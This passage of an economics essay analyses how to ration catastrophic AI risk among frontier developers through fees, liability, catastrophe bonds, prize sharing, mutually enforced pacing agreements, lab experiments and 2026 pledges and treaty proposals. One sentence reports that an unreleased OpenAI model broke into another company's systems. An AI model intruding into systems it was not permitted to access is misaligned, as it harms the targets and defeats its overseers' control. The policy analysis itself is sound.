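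Errors in measuring risk cause more trouble. If the regulator underestimates one developer's risk by half, that developer's recorded draw on the planner's path is still 1 basis point in the first year, but its true draw is 2. Under a tax on something easier to measure, such as computing power, a developer that made its system four times safer without using less compute would pay just as much. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, survey taxes on specific AI activities among other options, and list measurement and leakage among the problems. Leakage here would mean developers moving to countries that don't charge.

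### Published taxes on shared resources

Economists have worked out similar fees for other resources, though apparently not for AI risk. In the closest case, *Efficiency Inducing Tax for a Common Property Oligopoly* (Karp, 1992) derives a tax that makes rival firms extract a non-renewable common resource efficiently. For two standard types of demand, Karp shows that no feasible tax schedule fixed in advance by date would work, so the tax has to depend on how much of the resource is left.

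Akao (2007), in *Tax schemes in a class of differential games*, starts from a tax that Clemhout and Wan proposed in 1985 for a non-renewable resource with logarithmic benefits. Users pay the tax in the resource itself. Akao proves that with n users, any smooth tax of this kind must take (n − 1)/n of the last unit drawn, the same fraction as the money fee. In one version with five users, each keeps a fifth of its own draw and receives four-fifths of the amount the planner would allow it. A user who draws 6 units when the planner would allow 1 ends up with 2.

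A tax that makes the planner's path an equilibrium may leave other equilibria in place. Suppose η, the curvature of benefits, is 0.5 and each of five developers can draw at least 5.5 basis points a year. By Akao's formula, there is still an equilibrium under the tax in which all five draw at full capacity and exhaust the allowance in under four years. A different tax rules out that race but allows other equilibria in which users draw faster as the resource runs low. Akao finds that tradable permits avoid the problem if the government guarantees that every permit can be used, because permit holders then have no reason to worry about what others take.

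The correct tax also depends on how firms compete. *Efficiency Inducing Taxation for Polluting Oligopolists* (Benchekroun and Long, 1997) studies firms whose pollution builds up over time. Its tax on each unit of output rises with the stock of pollution, and it must rise more steeply if firms have committed to production schedules than if they adjust output to the current stock. For a risk allowance with logarithmic benefits, developers committed to schedules need no fee. If a regulator charged them a fee designed for rivals who respond to the remaining balance, they would use the allowance more slowly than the planner would.

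Benchekroun and Long also find that the best tax can start as a subsidy, even when untaxed firms would produce too much. Firms limit production because extra pollution would shrink the subsidy and turn it into a tax sooner. A regulator could in principle pay AI developers while the allowance is nearly full and charge them as it runs down, which might make the industry more willing to accept the scheme.

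Competition for customers complicates the design further. *Optimal taxation in a common resource oligopoly game* derives a tax for rival firms that share a renewable resource and finds that the tax cannot be defined when there are exactly two firms.

### Why liability after the event is a poor substitute

A developer pays a fee on every draw but pays damages only if a catastrophe occurs. In principle the two can have the same effect. If the developer responsible for a catastrophe owed $8 trillion, each basis point of risk would add $800 million to its expected damages, equal to the opening fee in the example. To keep matching the fee, damages would have to rise to $16 trillion by the time half the allowance was gone.

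No AI company could pay that. Lawyers call a defendant who can't pay the full damages "judgment-proof". Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, gives two examples of what a disaster can cost: about $125 billion for Hurricane Katrina, and about $16 trillion to the United States for the coronavirus pandemic.

Suppose a developer has $500 billion to lose. It could pay for the damage from a disaster like Hurricane Katrina, but for only 3% of the damage from a pandemic. Each basis point of pandemic risk then causes $1.6 billion in expected harm but costs the developer only $50 million in expected damages. That is a sixteenth of the charge needed, as measured by the example's opening fee. Even if the developer's charge rose as the allowance shrank, five rivals would use about 18% of the remaining allowance each year.

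After a catastrophe that killed everyone or ended human control, no court could award damages and nobody could collect them. Liability is therefore weakest for the outcomes that a risk allowance is meant to limit. Using a model of AI-powered products, Chen similarly finds that a well-designed liability rule can handle ordinary harm efficiently but not extreme risks, for which direct limits may work better.

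### The strict-liability bill

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill for US states called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The bill would make a frontier developer liable for catastrophic harm that its model causes, however careful the developer was. The harm must involve at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

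Victims would not have to prove negligence. The institute argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that they rarely could, because the company holds the evidence about a model's design and training. Developers couldn't use contracts to shift the cost to their customers. Each frontier developer that contributed to the model would be liable for the whole loss, and could then seek contributions from the others. Developers that publish a model's weights, the files needed to run it, would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years, including those caused by modified versions.

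The bill would make developers consider harm to strangers for which they can now hope to escape liability in court. It does not address how one developer uses up allowance that others could have used, because a rival that runs out of allowance has suffered no catastrophic harm. The five-year limit is also generous to developers, since nobody can recall published weights after five years.

The main objection is that the bill doesn't ensure developers can pay. Its findings describe harm that no victim or downstream company "can absorb or insure against", yet it doesn't require frontier developers to carry insurance or set money aside. A company with $500 billion would still lose at most $500 billion, whether the damage was $1 trillion or $16 trillion.

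Other proposals would reduce liability. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, has similar thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but it would shield developers from some lawsuits if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. OpenAI supports the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse if they opt into certification by private bodies that the government oversees. That could improve safety if certification is strict, but it would remove the threat of damages a company can afford, which is the part of liability that works.

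### Shared residual liability

Friedman proposes that if a developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for the damage in full, all the other frontier developers should have to pay the rest, with riskier companies paying more. American states have a similar arrangement for insurance companies, in which surviving insurers help pay the claims of one that fails.

Five developers with $500 billion each could together pay $2.5 trillion, about 16% of the cost of a pandemic, so most of the loss would still fall on the public. The scheme also needs something like the strict-liability bill, because it depends on courts finding the first company liable.

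A developer would now have to consider its rivals' risks as well as its own. In Friedman's account, this gives companies reason to watch each other and share safety tools. They might also form mutual insurance funds, as many large American law firms have done, and charge careless members more.

Companies may take more risk if others share the cost. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the responsible company spend everything it has before anyone else pays. This preserves the company's own incentive to limit risk but doesn't strengthen it. In the pandemic example, a developer still faces an expected bill of $50 million for each basis point it draws. Its four rivals together face another $200 million, but that affects the developer's choice only if they can put pressure on it.

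Shared liability could make a race worse if damages exceed what the whole industry can pay. In Tan's race model, a loss that falls equally on the company that deploys first and the one that follows doesn't affect the decision to deploy early. Ordinary liability discourages early deployment because it falls only on the leader. Shared liability for damages that large would bankrupt the follower too, which removes the deterrent.

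In the earlier example, deployment costs 10 and is 90% likely to be safe. If each company can pay at most 100, ordinary liability raises the lowest value at which a company deploys from 11 to 22. Shared liability for a disaster that ruins both companies brings it back to 11. Friedman's proposal therefore depends heavily on whether companies can discipline their competitors, and a company that can't may try to get ahead of them instead.

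The formula for each company's share is another weak point. Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from compute, the number of parameters in a model and AI revenue. These are easy to measure, but they mostly reflect a company's size. Unless the formula also accounted for safety, a company that tested its models thoroughly would owe as much as an equally large one that didn't.

### Catastrophe bonds

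*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, January 2026) proposes adapting catastrophe bonds, which insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes, to cover AI disasters. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity in advance, and the developer would pay them a yearly return for bearing the risk. If a defined AI disaster occurred, the entity would use the money for compensation and the investors would lose it.

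The developer's payment would depend on an independent index of its safety practices, so a riskier company would pay more every year, even if it never caused a disaster. This makes the bond the closest of the three proposals to a corrective fee.

The proposal assumes investors would expect to lose an average of 2% of their money a year. They would want a return of five to seven times that, or 10% to 14%, because the risk is so uncertain. If five companies each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million of total cover. With regulation and growing confidence, AI Frontiers suggests cover could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

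Even the larger sum is tiny beside a $16 trillion disaster, and the initial sum is below the strict-liability bill's $1 billion threshold for property damage. The effect on a developer's choices would also be small. Suppose a company has $100 million of cover and a catastrophe would use up all of it. One more basis point of risk adds $10,000 to the expected loss, so at the proposed prices the company would pay another $50,000 to $70,000 a year. Each company would need more than $1 trillion of cover to match the example's corrective fee of $800 million.

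The bonds also leave out the worst outcomes. An investor who dies in a catastrophe loses everything whether or not he owns the bond, so he has no reason to charge for that risk. AI Frontiers argues that better safety practices would reduce extinction risk as well. That is plausible where the same precautions prevent both extinction and smaller disasters, but a company could also improve its score by concentrating on preventing small, insurable accidents.

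Payout rules trade off speed and accuracy. Waiting for a court to assign blame is accurate but slow. Paying when a measurable event occurs, such as an AI system gaining access to resources above a set limit, is quicker, but someone has to decide in advance which events count. A third option is to pay once losses across the industry pass a certain level. This avoids disputes about who was responsible, but it spreads the cost of one company's failure over the others, which weakens each company's reason to be careful.

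The most serious difficulty is the safety index, which would have to distinguish between companies' catastrophic risks. Current evaluators can't do this to within a basis point. AI Frontiers suggests that if investors refused to buy the bonds at plausible prices, that would be a sign that the risk was higher than people had assumed. It could equally mean that investors couldn't estimate the risk, or didn't want an asset likely to fail just as AI shares were crashing.

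### Liability of twice the shared loss

Tan calculates how large a private penalty would have to be to stop companies deploying too early. Suppose the leader must pay an extra amount L if its system causes a catastrophe, and the winner takes the whole prize. In the notation of the earlier model, it then deploys when the value of AGI exceeds

(I + (1 − p)L)/p

The planner's threshold has 2D in place of L, where D is the loss to each of the two players. The two thresholds are therefore equal when L = 2D, which Tan calls the double liability rule. If the planner also counted harm to the public, L would have to equal the total harm to the players and the public.

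Tan wants the leader to put the money in escrow or a catastrophe bond before deployment, and to forfeit the money if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, even if no disaster follows. Setting the money aside in advance solves the problem of collecting it after a catastrophe. The formula assumes that the leader pays only if its system fails. Because a leader that deploys without a certificate would forfeit the money for certain, the penalty needs to be only 2(1 − p)D, the expected loss to both players.

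The table shows these amounts for a system that costs 10 to deploy and is 90% likely to be safe. The last column gives Tan's alternative, the share of the prize that the follower would have to receive.

| Loss to each player | Penalty if the system fails | Certain penalty for deploying without a certificate | Follower's share of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 20 | 33.3% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 47.6% |
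| 10,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 49.8% |

Tan concedes that no company or government could post twice the cost of global ruin, and recommends the rule mainly for disasters that people would survive. A developer with $500 billion could cover a disaster on the scale of Katrina in full, but not a pandemic. If it forfeited only the expected harm, a 10% risk of a pandemic would cost $1.6 trillion, still more than it has. A 1% risk would cost $160 billion, and a 0.01% risk $1.6 billion. Companies could therefore pay in advance for small risks of disasters that are too large for them to cover.

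Such a penalty depends on accurate certification. If a certifier wrongly approves a dangerous system, the company keeps its money and has no extra reason to wait. Tan also acknowledges that a company might willingly forfeit a large sum to gain total strategic dominance.

In the table's first row, a leader that deploys at the planner's threshold expects to lose 10, so even the full penalty doesn't make deployment attractive in its own right. The leader deploys because it would expect to lose the same amount if its rival deployed first.

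### Sharing the prize

Tan's other solution removes that pressure by giving the follower part of the reward. The share it needs is

S = (1 − p)D/(I + 2(1 − p)D)

With this share, a company that deploys at the planner's threshold expects to break even, and so does its rival. Tan suggests a windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020 as an agreement to redistribute profits from AGI.

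Companies could afford prize sharing more easily than liability, because the winner pays out of money it has already made. But the required share approaches half as the potential catastrophe gets worse, and small errors in the share then change the deployment threshold a lot. With a loss of 1,000 to each player, the planner would deploy at a value of 233, which requires a share of 47.6%. A share of 45% would lower the threshold to 111. At a share of exactly half, nobody would ever want to go first, because the leader alone pays the cost of deployment. Tan would rather set the share too high than too low, because people can recover from a delay but not from global ruin.

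Extended to five companies, the formula gives each of the four followers 19.6% of the prize when the loss is 1,000, so the winner hands over 78%. As the loss grows, the share handed over approaches 80%. With five developers, the corrective fee takes the same fraction of the marginal benefit. Shareholders who have paid for data centres in the hope of winning would probably resist giving up that much.

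Collecting the money could also be hard. Tan's race is dangerous because the winner may gain decisive power over its rivals, and such a winner could refuse to pay. Market power and military advantage are also harder to divide than profits. A windfall clause is therefore most believable when companies expect the winner to remain subject to the law, but then the prize is smaller and they have less reason to race.

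## Agreements that developers enforce on each other

Fees, damages and windfall clauses all need an authority with the power to collect the money. Rival countries have no such authority over them, so their developers can only enforce an agreement on each other. The obvious way is to threaten to start racing again if anyone cheats.

*The Great Fish War: A Cooperative Solution* (Cowens and Lewis, 1982) applied this idea to shared fisheries. People who use a common resource meet repeatedly, so they can retaliate if someone takes too much. *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (Cave, 1987) studied such agreements in Levhari and Mirman's fish war. The agreement collapses if any country breaks it, and the countries return to the equilibrium in which each bases its catch only on the current stock. The harshest version is a grim trigger, a strategy of showing restraint until the first breach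 and racing permanently afterward.

A rule that depends only on the balance can't hold two developers to the planner's path, because one of them can use up the plan's next instalment early. A trigger strategy avoids this by responding to how much each developer drew, so the developers need to know each other's draws as well as the total.

### Whether cheating pays

Suppose two developers, A and B, share the 100 basis points of the running example, with logarithmic benefits and a discount factor of 0.95. An enforced cap still holds the total at 1%, and the agreement covers only the pace. On the planner's path each draws 2.5% of the remaining allowance every year, and its discounted benefits add up to −93.3. (The totals are negative because they add up logarithms of fractions. Only the differences between them matter.)

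If A cheats in the first year while B still draws 2.5 basis points, A's best draw is 4.9 basis points. B sees this, and from the second year on both race, each taking 4.8% of what remains. A's benefits then come to −98.5, hardly better than the −98.9 it would get if both raced from the start. Cheating hurts A as much as losing 23% of the allowance would, so the threat of a race deters A from cheating.

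It also works for more developers. With n of them, nobody gains by cheating when

[β/(1 − β)] × log(1 + (n − 1)(1 − β)) ≥ log(1 + (n − 1)β)

The two sides are equal when the discount factor β is 0.5, whatever the value of n, and the condition holds for any higher β. Five developers can therefore sustain the planner's path as easily as two, provided each values next year at least half as much as this year. Neither Cowens and Lewis nor Cave wrote about AI, so these figures come from applying their method to a stock that never regrows.

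A lower curvature of benefits, η, makes cheating more tempting. With η at 0.5, A would take 30 basis points in the year it cheated, but it would still end up as badly off as if it had lost 41% of the allowance.

All this assumes that the game has no known last year. If unused risk lapses after ten years, both developers will use as much as they can in the tenth year, however well they have behaved. Good behaviour in the ninth year then brings no reward, so they race in that year too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year. A regulator who wanted developers to police each other would have to avoid announcing a final date.

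### The cost of carrying out the threat

A fish stock can recover after countries overfish for a few years to punish a cheat, but a risk allowance can't recover after developers race for the same reason. After five years of racing, two developers have 61 basis points left, 16 fewer than the 77 they would have on the planner's path. Punishment is even worse without an enforced cap, because developers then punish each other by running extra risks of catastrophe, which fall mostly on people who had no part in the agreement.

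Since punishment hurts the developer that imposes it, A may doubt that B would go through with it. Once A has cheated, racing forever would hurt each developer as much as losing a quarter of the remaining allowance, so both would rather return to the plan without any punishment. If A expects B to agree to that, A benefits from cheating. It gains as much as it would from a 0.9% larger allowance, while B loses as much as it would from a 2.4% smaller one, and A can cheat again the next year.

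Cave therefore asks which agreements would survive if the players could renegotiate whenever it suited all of them. He concludes that threats can leave all players better off, but that repeated or severe defections limit how much they can cooperate afterwards.

B has less reason to waive a milder punishment. In the logarithmic model, one year of racing followed by a return to the plan is enough to make cheating unprofitable, and each developer loses only about 1.4% of the remaining allowance.

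Better still, the developers could subtract the excess from A's later draws. After A's breach, 92.6 basis points remain. B keeps the 47.5 it would have had anyway, and A gets the other 45.1. A ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had complied, and neither developer uses up risk just to punish the breach. B loses nothing and has no reason to renegotiate. This amounts to owned shares without a regulator, though B must still be ready to race as a last resort if A refuses to cut back.

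Mild punishments matter even more when developers can't measure each other's draws accurately. Suppose errors in these estimates set off a false alarm in one year out of ten. Under a grim trigger, the first false alarm ends the agreement for good, and the developers lose on average about two-thirds of the gains from cooperating. If each alarm leads to only one year of racing, they lose about 9%. Today's risk estimates differ so widely that a grim trigger would be a poor choice for AI, even though it deters cheating most strongly.

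### Newcomers and the last large release

Suppose a third developer refuses to join the pair. If A and B keep cooperating with each other, the newcomer ends up with half the allowance, like the developer that stayed out of the consortium, which is worth 13% more to it than joining for a third. A and B could threaten to race each other as well unless it joined, and a three-way race would leave the newcomer as badly off as joining with only 45% of the allowance. But A and B would each lose another 21% by carrying out that threat, so the newcomer might not believe them.

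Walker, Weikard and Richter (2015), in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Fish Pact under Endogenous Risk*, found something similar in a fish war where heavier fishing makes the stock more likely to collapse for good. They tested whether an agreement among all countries would hold, meaning that no country would gain by leaving while the rest kept cooperating. When they counted only profits after the stock had settled at its new level, the agreement could hold for any number of countries, because a country that left could set off a rush that wiped out the fish. But countries also profit during the rush, and when the researchers included the fish caught while the stock declined, the agreement held for at most two countries, and only if they were patient enough and the fish grew slowly enough.

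A risk allowance never settles at a level above zero, so a developer makes all its gains while the allowance is shrinking. The more pessimistic of their results applies here. It also matches the example above, in which two developers keep to an agreement but a third prefers to stay out.

Outsiders can also challenge an agreement in court. *Reforming Fisheries* describes a fishery in which one part of the catch quota went to a voluntary cooperative and the rest to fishermen who preferred to compete. The least skilled fishermen joined the cooperative. They shared equipment and let their most efficient members do the fishing, which raised the fishery's profits by at least 33%. Two independents who had lost out then sued, and the cooperative ended. AI companies that agreed to slow down together could expect similar lawsuits, since competition law is generally hostile to agreements between rivals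 to restrict output.

The threat of racing also stops deterring developers when releases are large. In the earlier case, 10 basis points remain and the next important system needs all of them. Releasing it is worth 100 now or 120 after another year of testing, which is 114 after discounting, so a planner would wait. Under the agreement, it is A's turn. If B releases its own system today, B gets 100, and A can't punish B by racing because B has used the entire remaining allowance.

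This weakens earlier promises too. If both developers know that someone will take the last 10 basis points whatever happens, then restraint over the previous 10 won't get them better treatment later. In the model with logarithmic benefits and draws of any size, some of the allowance always remains to compete for, which is partly why the threat looks so strong there. Developers who also trade or share research with each other could still threaten to stop doing so.

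### Breaches that come to light late

In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms and a rising safety threshold, nobody enforces a cap, and the firms hold back because they fear shared ruin. Fudenberg and Koh prove that a grim trigger, in which each firm answers racing by racing from then on, can keep both firms advancing at the speed of safety progress exactly when each prefers that outcome to both racing. The proof requires that the hazard never exceed (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety progress and α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits. Under this condition, the threat to race is believable because a firm whose rival races would rather race too.

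Firms can also use such threats to enforce agreements to take risks. Fudenberg and Koh also find conditions under which two patient firms do better by taking turns at risky development, each trusting the other to keep to its turn, than by staying safe. An agreement that suits the developers can therefore leave the public in more danger than pacing would.

The analysis so far assumes that each firm immediately sees what the other is doing. Real companies build models internally long before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, L, during which a new model is secret. A firm that breaks the agreement can race unobserved for that long. By the time its rival responds, the firm has a lead of (1 − g)L that the rival never closes.

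Take their earlier figures, where α is 2, a rival's progress lowers profits at a rate β of 1, g is 1/2 and the discount rate is 3, and let the hazard be a constant 0.9 above the threshold. For each unit of current profit, pacing forever is worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.4. A cheating firm's profits grow at 1.5 while its rival still paces and at 1 once the rival races. Subtracting these from the discount rate plus the hazard gives 2.4 and 2.9, and cheating is worth

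(1 − e^(−2.4L))/2.4 + e^(−2.4L)/2.9

The first term covers the period of secrecy, and the second covers the race that follows, including the profit from the lead. With no lag, the total is 0.345, the same as racing from the start. It rises to 0.395 at a lag of 0.5 and passes 0.4 at a lag of about 0.61. Developers therefore keep to the agreed pace only if rivals would learn of a breach within about 0.61 units of time.

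At a discount rate of 5% a year, the example's limit of 0.61 units is more than 36 years, which seems easy to meet. With the faster profit growth considered earlier (50% a year from a firm's own racing, minus 47% from its rival's), the longest lag that pacing can survive is much shorter and depends on how dangerous it is to go beyond the threshold.

| Hazard above the safety threshold | Longest lag |
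|---|---|
| 2% a year | 7 months |
| 3% a year | 19 months |
| 5% a year | 3.2 years |
| 10% a year | 6.8 years |

At a hazard of 2%, a firm that could hide a new model for nine months would break the agreement. A secret head start is worth less when racing is more dangerous. Once the effective hazard reaches (1 − g)α, here 25% a year, firms can sustain pacing however long a breach stays hidden. Below (1 − g)(α − β), or 1.5% a year, they can't sustain it even if they learn of breaches almost immediately.

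A pledge that covers only released models therefore leaves out internal progress, which matters most. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms would benefit from committing to reveal that progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the firm. This would make pacing possible in more cases but wouldn't guarantee it, because racing is an equilibrium at every lag if each firm expects the other to race.

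Their model probably understates the problem with secret AI models, because it assumes they earn nothing and endanger nobody until the firm deploys them. Real companies use unreleased models to help build the next ones, which could turn a hidden head start into a larger lead. An unreleased OpenAI model has also already broken into another company's systems.

Delays in noticing a breach do less damage to an agreement about a capped allowance. With logarithmic benefits, a developer wouldn't gain by cheating even if its rivals took more than 50 years to notice. A secret cheat wants to save most of the allowance for later, just as an honest developer does, so it gains little from the time before it is noticed. With η at 0.5, an agreement between two developers can tolerate a delay of 11 years, but an agreement among five can tolerate only two years. If a breach stays hidden for three years, one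 of the five can take 73 of the 100 basis points before anyone reacts.

### What people do in experiments

The theory shows only that players could hold each other to the best path. *An Experimental Investigation of Cooperation in the Dynamic Common Pool Game* (Vespa, 2020) tested whether they would, using pairs of people who shared a resource that grew over time. They would earn the most by letting it grow before taking much, and a grim trigger could have supported that. To keep the game simple, players had at most three choices in each round.

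People found it hard to cooperate, even when they had a lot to gain. Their most common behaviour fitted rules that depend only on the current stock, as in the fish war, although such behaviour became less common as the rewards for cooperating rose. In ordinary repeated games, where every round is the same, most people learn to reward cooperation and punish cheating when the future matters enough. Vespa's evidence suggests that a changing stock makes it harder to guess what the other player will do. AI developers face both a changing stock and changing technology.

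The risk allowance is more like a stock that never regrows. *A Survey on Dynamic Common Pool Resources* (Djiguemde, 2020) describes a 1997 experiment by Gardner and colleagues in which groups of ten people ordered tokens that stood for groundwater. Each token ordered made later tokens more expensive for everybody, and the game ended early if the price rose too high for anyone to profit. The game could run for ten rounds, but two inexperienced groups lasted three and two rounds, and an experienced group lasted four.

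Gardner and colleagues then tried limiting groups to five people and, separately, giving each person in a group of ten a quota of 25 tokens. The groups of five lasted five to eight of a possible 20 rounds, and the groups with quotas lasted three to seven. Both restrictions raised the players' combined earnings as a share of the maximum possible. In their first decisions, players without quotas ordered even more than the non-cooperative equilibrium predicts, while players with quotas ordered about what it predicts.

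Talking seems to help groups conserve a shared resource more than punishment does. In an experiment by Janssen and colleagues, groups of five harvested tokens from a shared computer grid in real time, and players who could neither talk nor punish soon emptied it. When players could send written messages, they harvested less and let the tokens grow back. Letting them pay to punish each other without being able to talk did not raise group earnings. After these options were removed, groups that had only been able to talk kept cooperating, but cooperation faded in groups that had been able to talk and punish.

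*The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability* reports another laboratory test, in which the amount people took in one round determined the stock in the next. In its model, people without any agreement preserve a resource that regrows fast enough and deplete one that regrows slowly. In the laboratory, fast regrowth wasn't enough by itself, and the outcome also depended on how many players had shown beforehand that they would follow a rule even when doing so left them worse off. Preserving an allowance that never regrows depends entirely on people who will follow rules in this way.

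Two studies from 2026 use a game about an AI race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 but could then lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

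Two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 points each. If both always chose Unsafe, they could expect about 61 points at the lowest maximum risk, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. They therefore had a strong joint interest in choosing Safe in the two riskier versions. Yet people often chose Unsafe even when the maximum risk was 90%, and Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups, the comparison they had planned in advance. People's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either.

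In 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the odds of an Unsafe choice were roughly 1.8 to 1.9 times as high when the opponent's last move was Unsafe, according to the fullest statistical models. People who had fallen behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often, and those who began with Unsafe tended to keep choosing it. These patterns come from exploratory analysis, so they need to be tested again.

The results only partly fit a trigger strategy. Players did answer Unsafe with Unsafe, as the threat requires, but many started the race themselves, and their responses to each other kept it going. The game also doesn't model a shared catastrophe, since a setback hurts only the winner.

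In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game and extended it to as many as five players. They first tested the models' understanding with 41 short questions about the rules, payoffs and state of the race. Some models recalled the rules well but lost track of positions or miscalculated expected payoffs. Giving a model correct arithmetic, or changing the labels it used for its answers, could change its later choices even though the game was the same.

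The seven models tested had no common strategy. Models with similar overall rates of Unsafe choices responded differently to opponents and to falling behind, and adding players had no consistent effect. It would therefore be a mistake to use simulated races between language models as evidence of how companies will behave. The results are also a reason to worry about letting AI agents run an agreement on a company's behalf, because a trigger strategy depends on an accurate record of who did what.

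### Pledges and treaty proposals in late 2026

An agreement that developers enforce on each other has to define a breach, let them detect one, and set out a response. By late 2026, many people in the industry had said they wanted to be able to slow down, but nobody had signed an agreement that did all three.

On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". In it, they ask the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). Signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By September, 1,386 people had signed. The statement doesn't call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, 2026). Because it doesn't bind any company, there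 are no commitments to monitor or enforce.

Company leaders were sympathetic. OpenAI responded that the world may at some point need to pace AI progress, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the day after the statement appeared that he had discussed the need to slow down. It also describes a growing consensus that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no lab could risk slowing down alone. In September Amodei published an essay arguing for pacing, and Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading firms' profits.

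These remarks may still be useful where pacing and racing are both equilibria. A firm will then pace only if it believes its rivals will too, and public statements could make that easier to believe. But such statements are easy to make, and a company that planned to race in secret would have every reason to make them too.

Treaty proposals are much more specific. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and adds its own. Most would regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The suggested thresholds run from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. The paper's own treaty would require audits of models, security and management above a threshold, and would let a network of government AI safety institutes halt development if the network judged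 the risks unacceptable, so it includes both monitoring and a penalty. The paper acknowledges that the tests used in these audits can't yet certify a model as safe.

The strictest of these plans comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would look for hidden chips, and the coalition could impose economic sanctions on countries that stayed out.

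Scher and colleagues think an agreement should include everyone mainly because newcomers could catch up. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries made a pact but nobody enforced it elsewhere, it might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

| | Monitoring | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|
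| "Pacing the Frontier" | None, but asks for tools to be built | None |
| Company leaders' statements | None | None |
| Scholefield and colleagues' treaty | Audits | Institutes can halt development |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Chip tracking, inspections, whistleblowers | Sanctions and other pressure |

Both treaties punish a breach without a return to racing, so enforcing them wouldn't use up any of the allowance. Fudenberg and Koh mention a harsher idea with the same advantage, in which the United States and China each threaten to sabotage or destroy the other's data centres. Such a threat might deter cheating very well, but a false alarm could start a war.

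Neither treaty sets a limit on total risk. Scher and colleagues' threshold applies to each training run, so a country could do many runs just below it if the coalition approved them. Scher and colleagues concede that better algorithms will make models at the threshold more capable over time, and that governments do not yet have the political will to sign.
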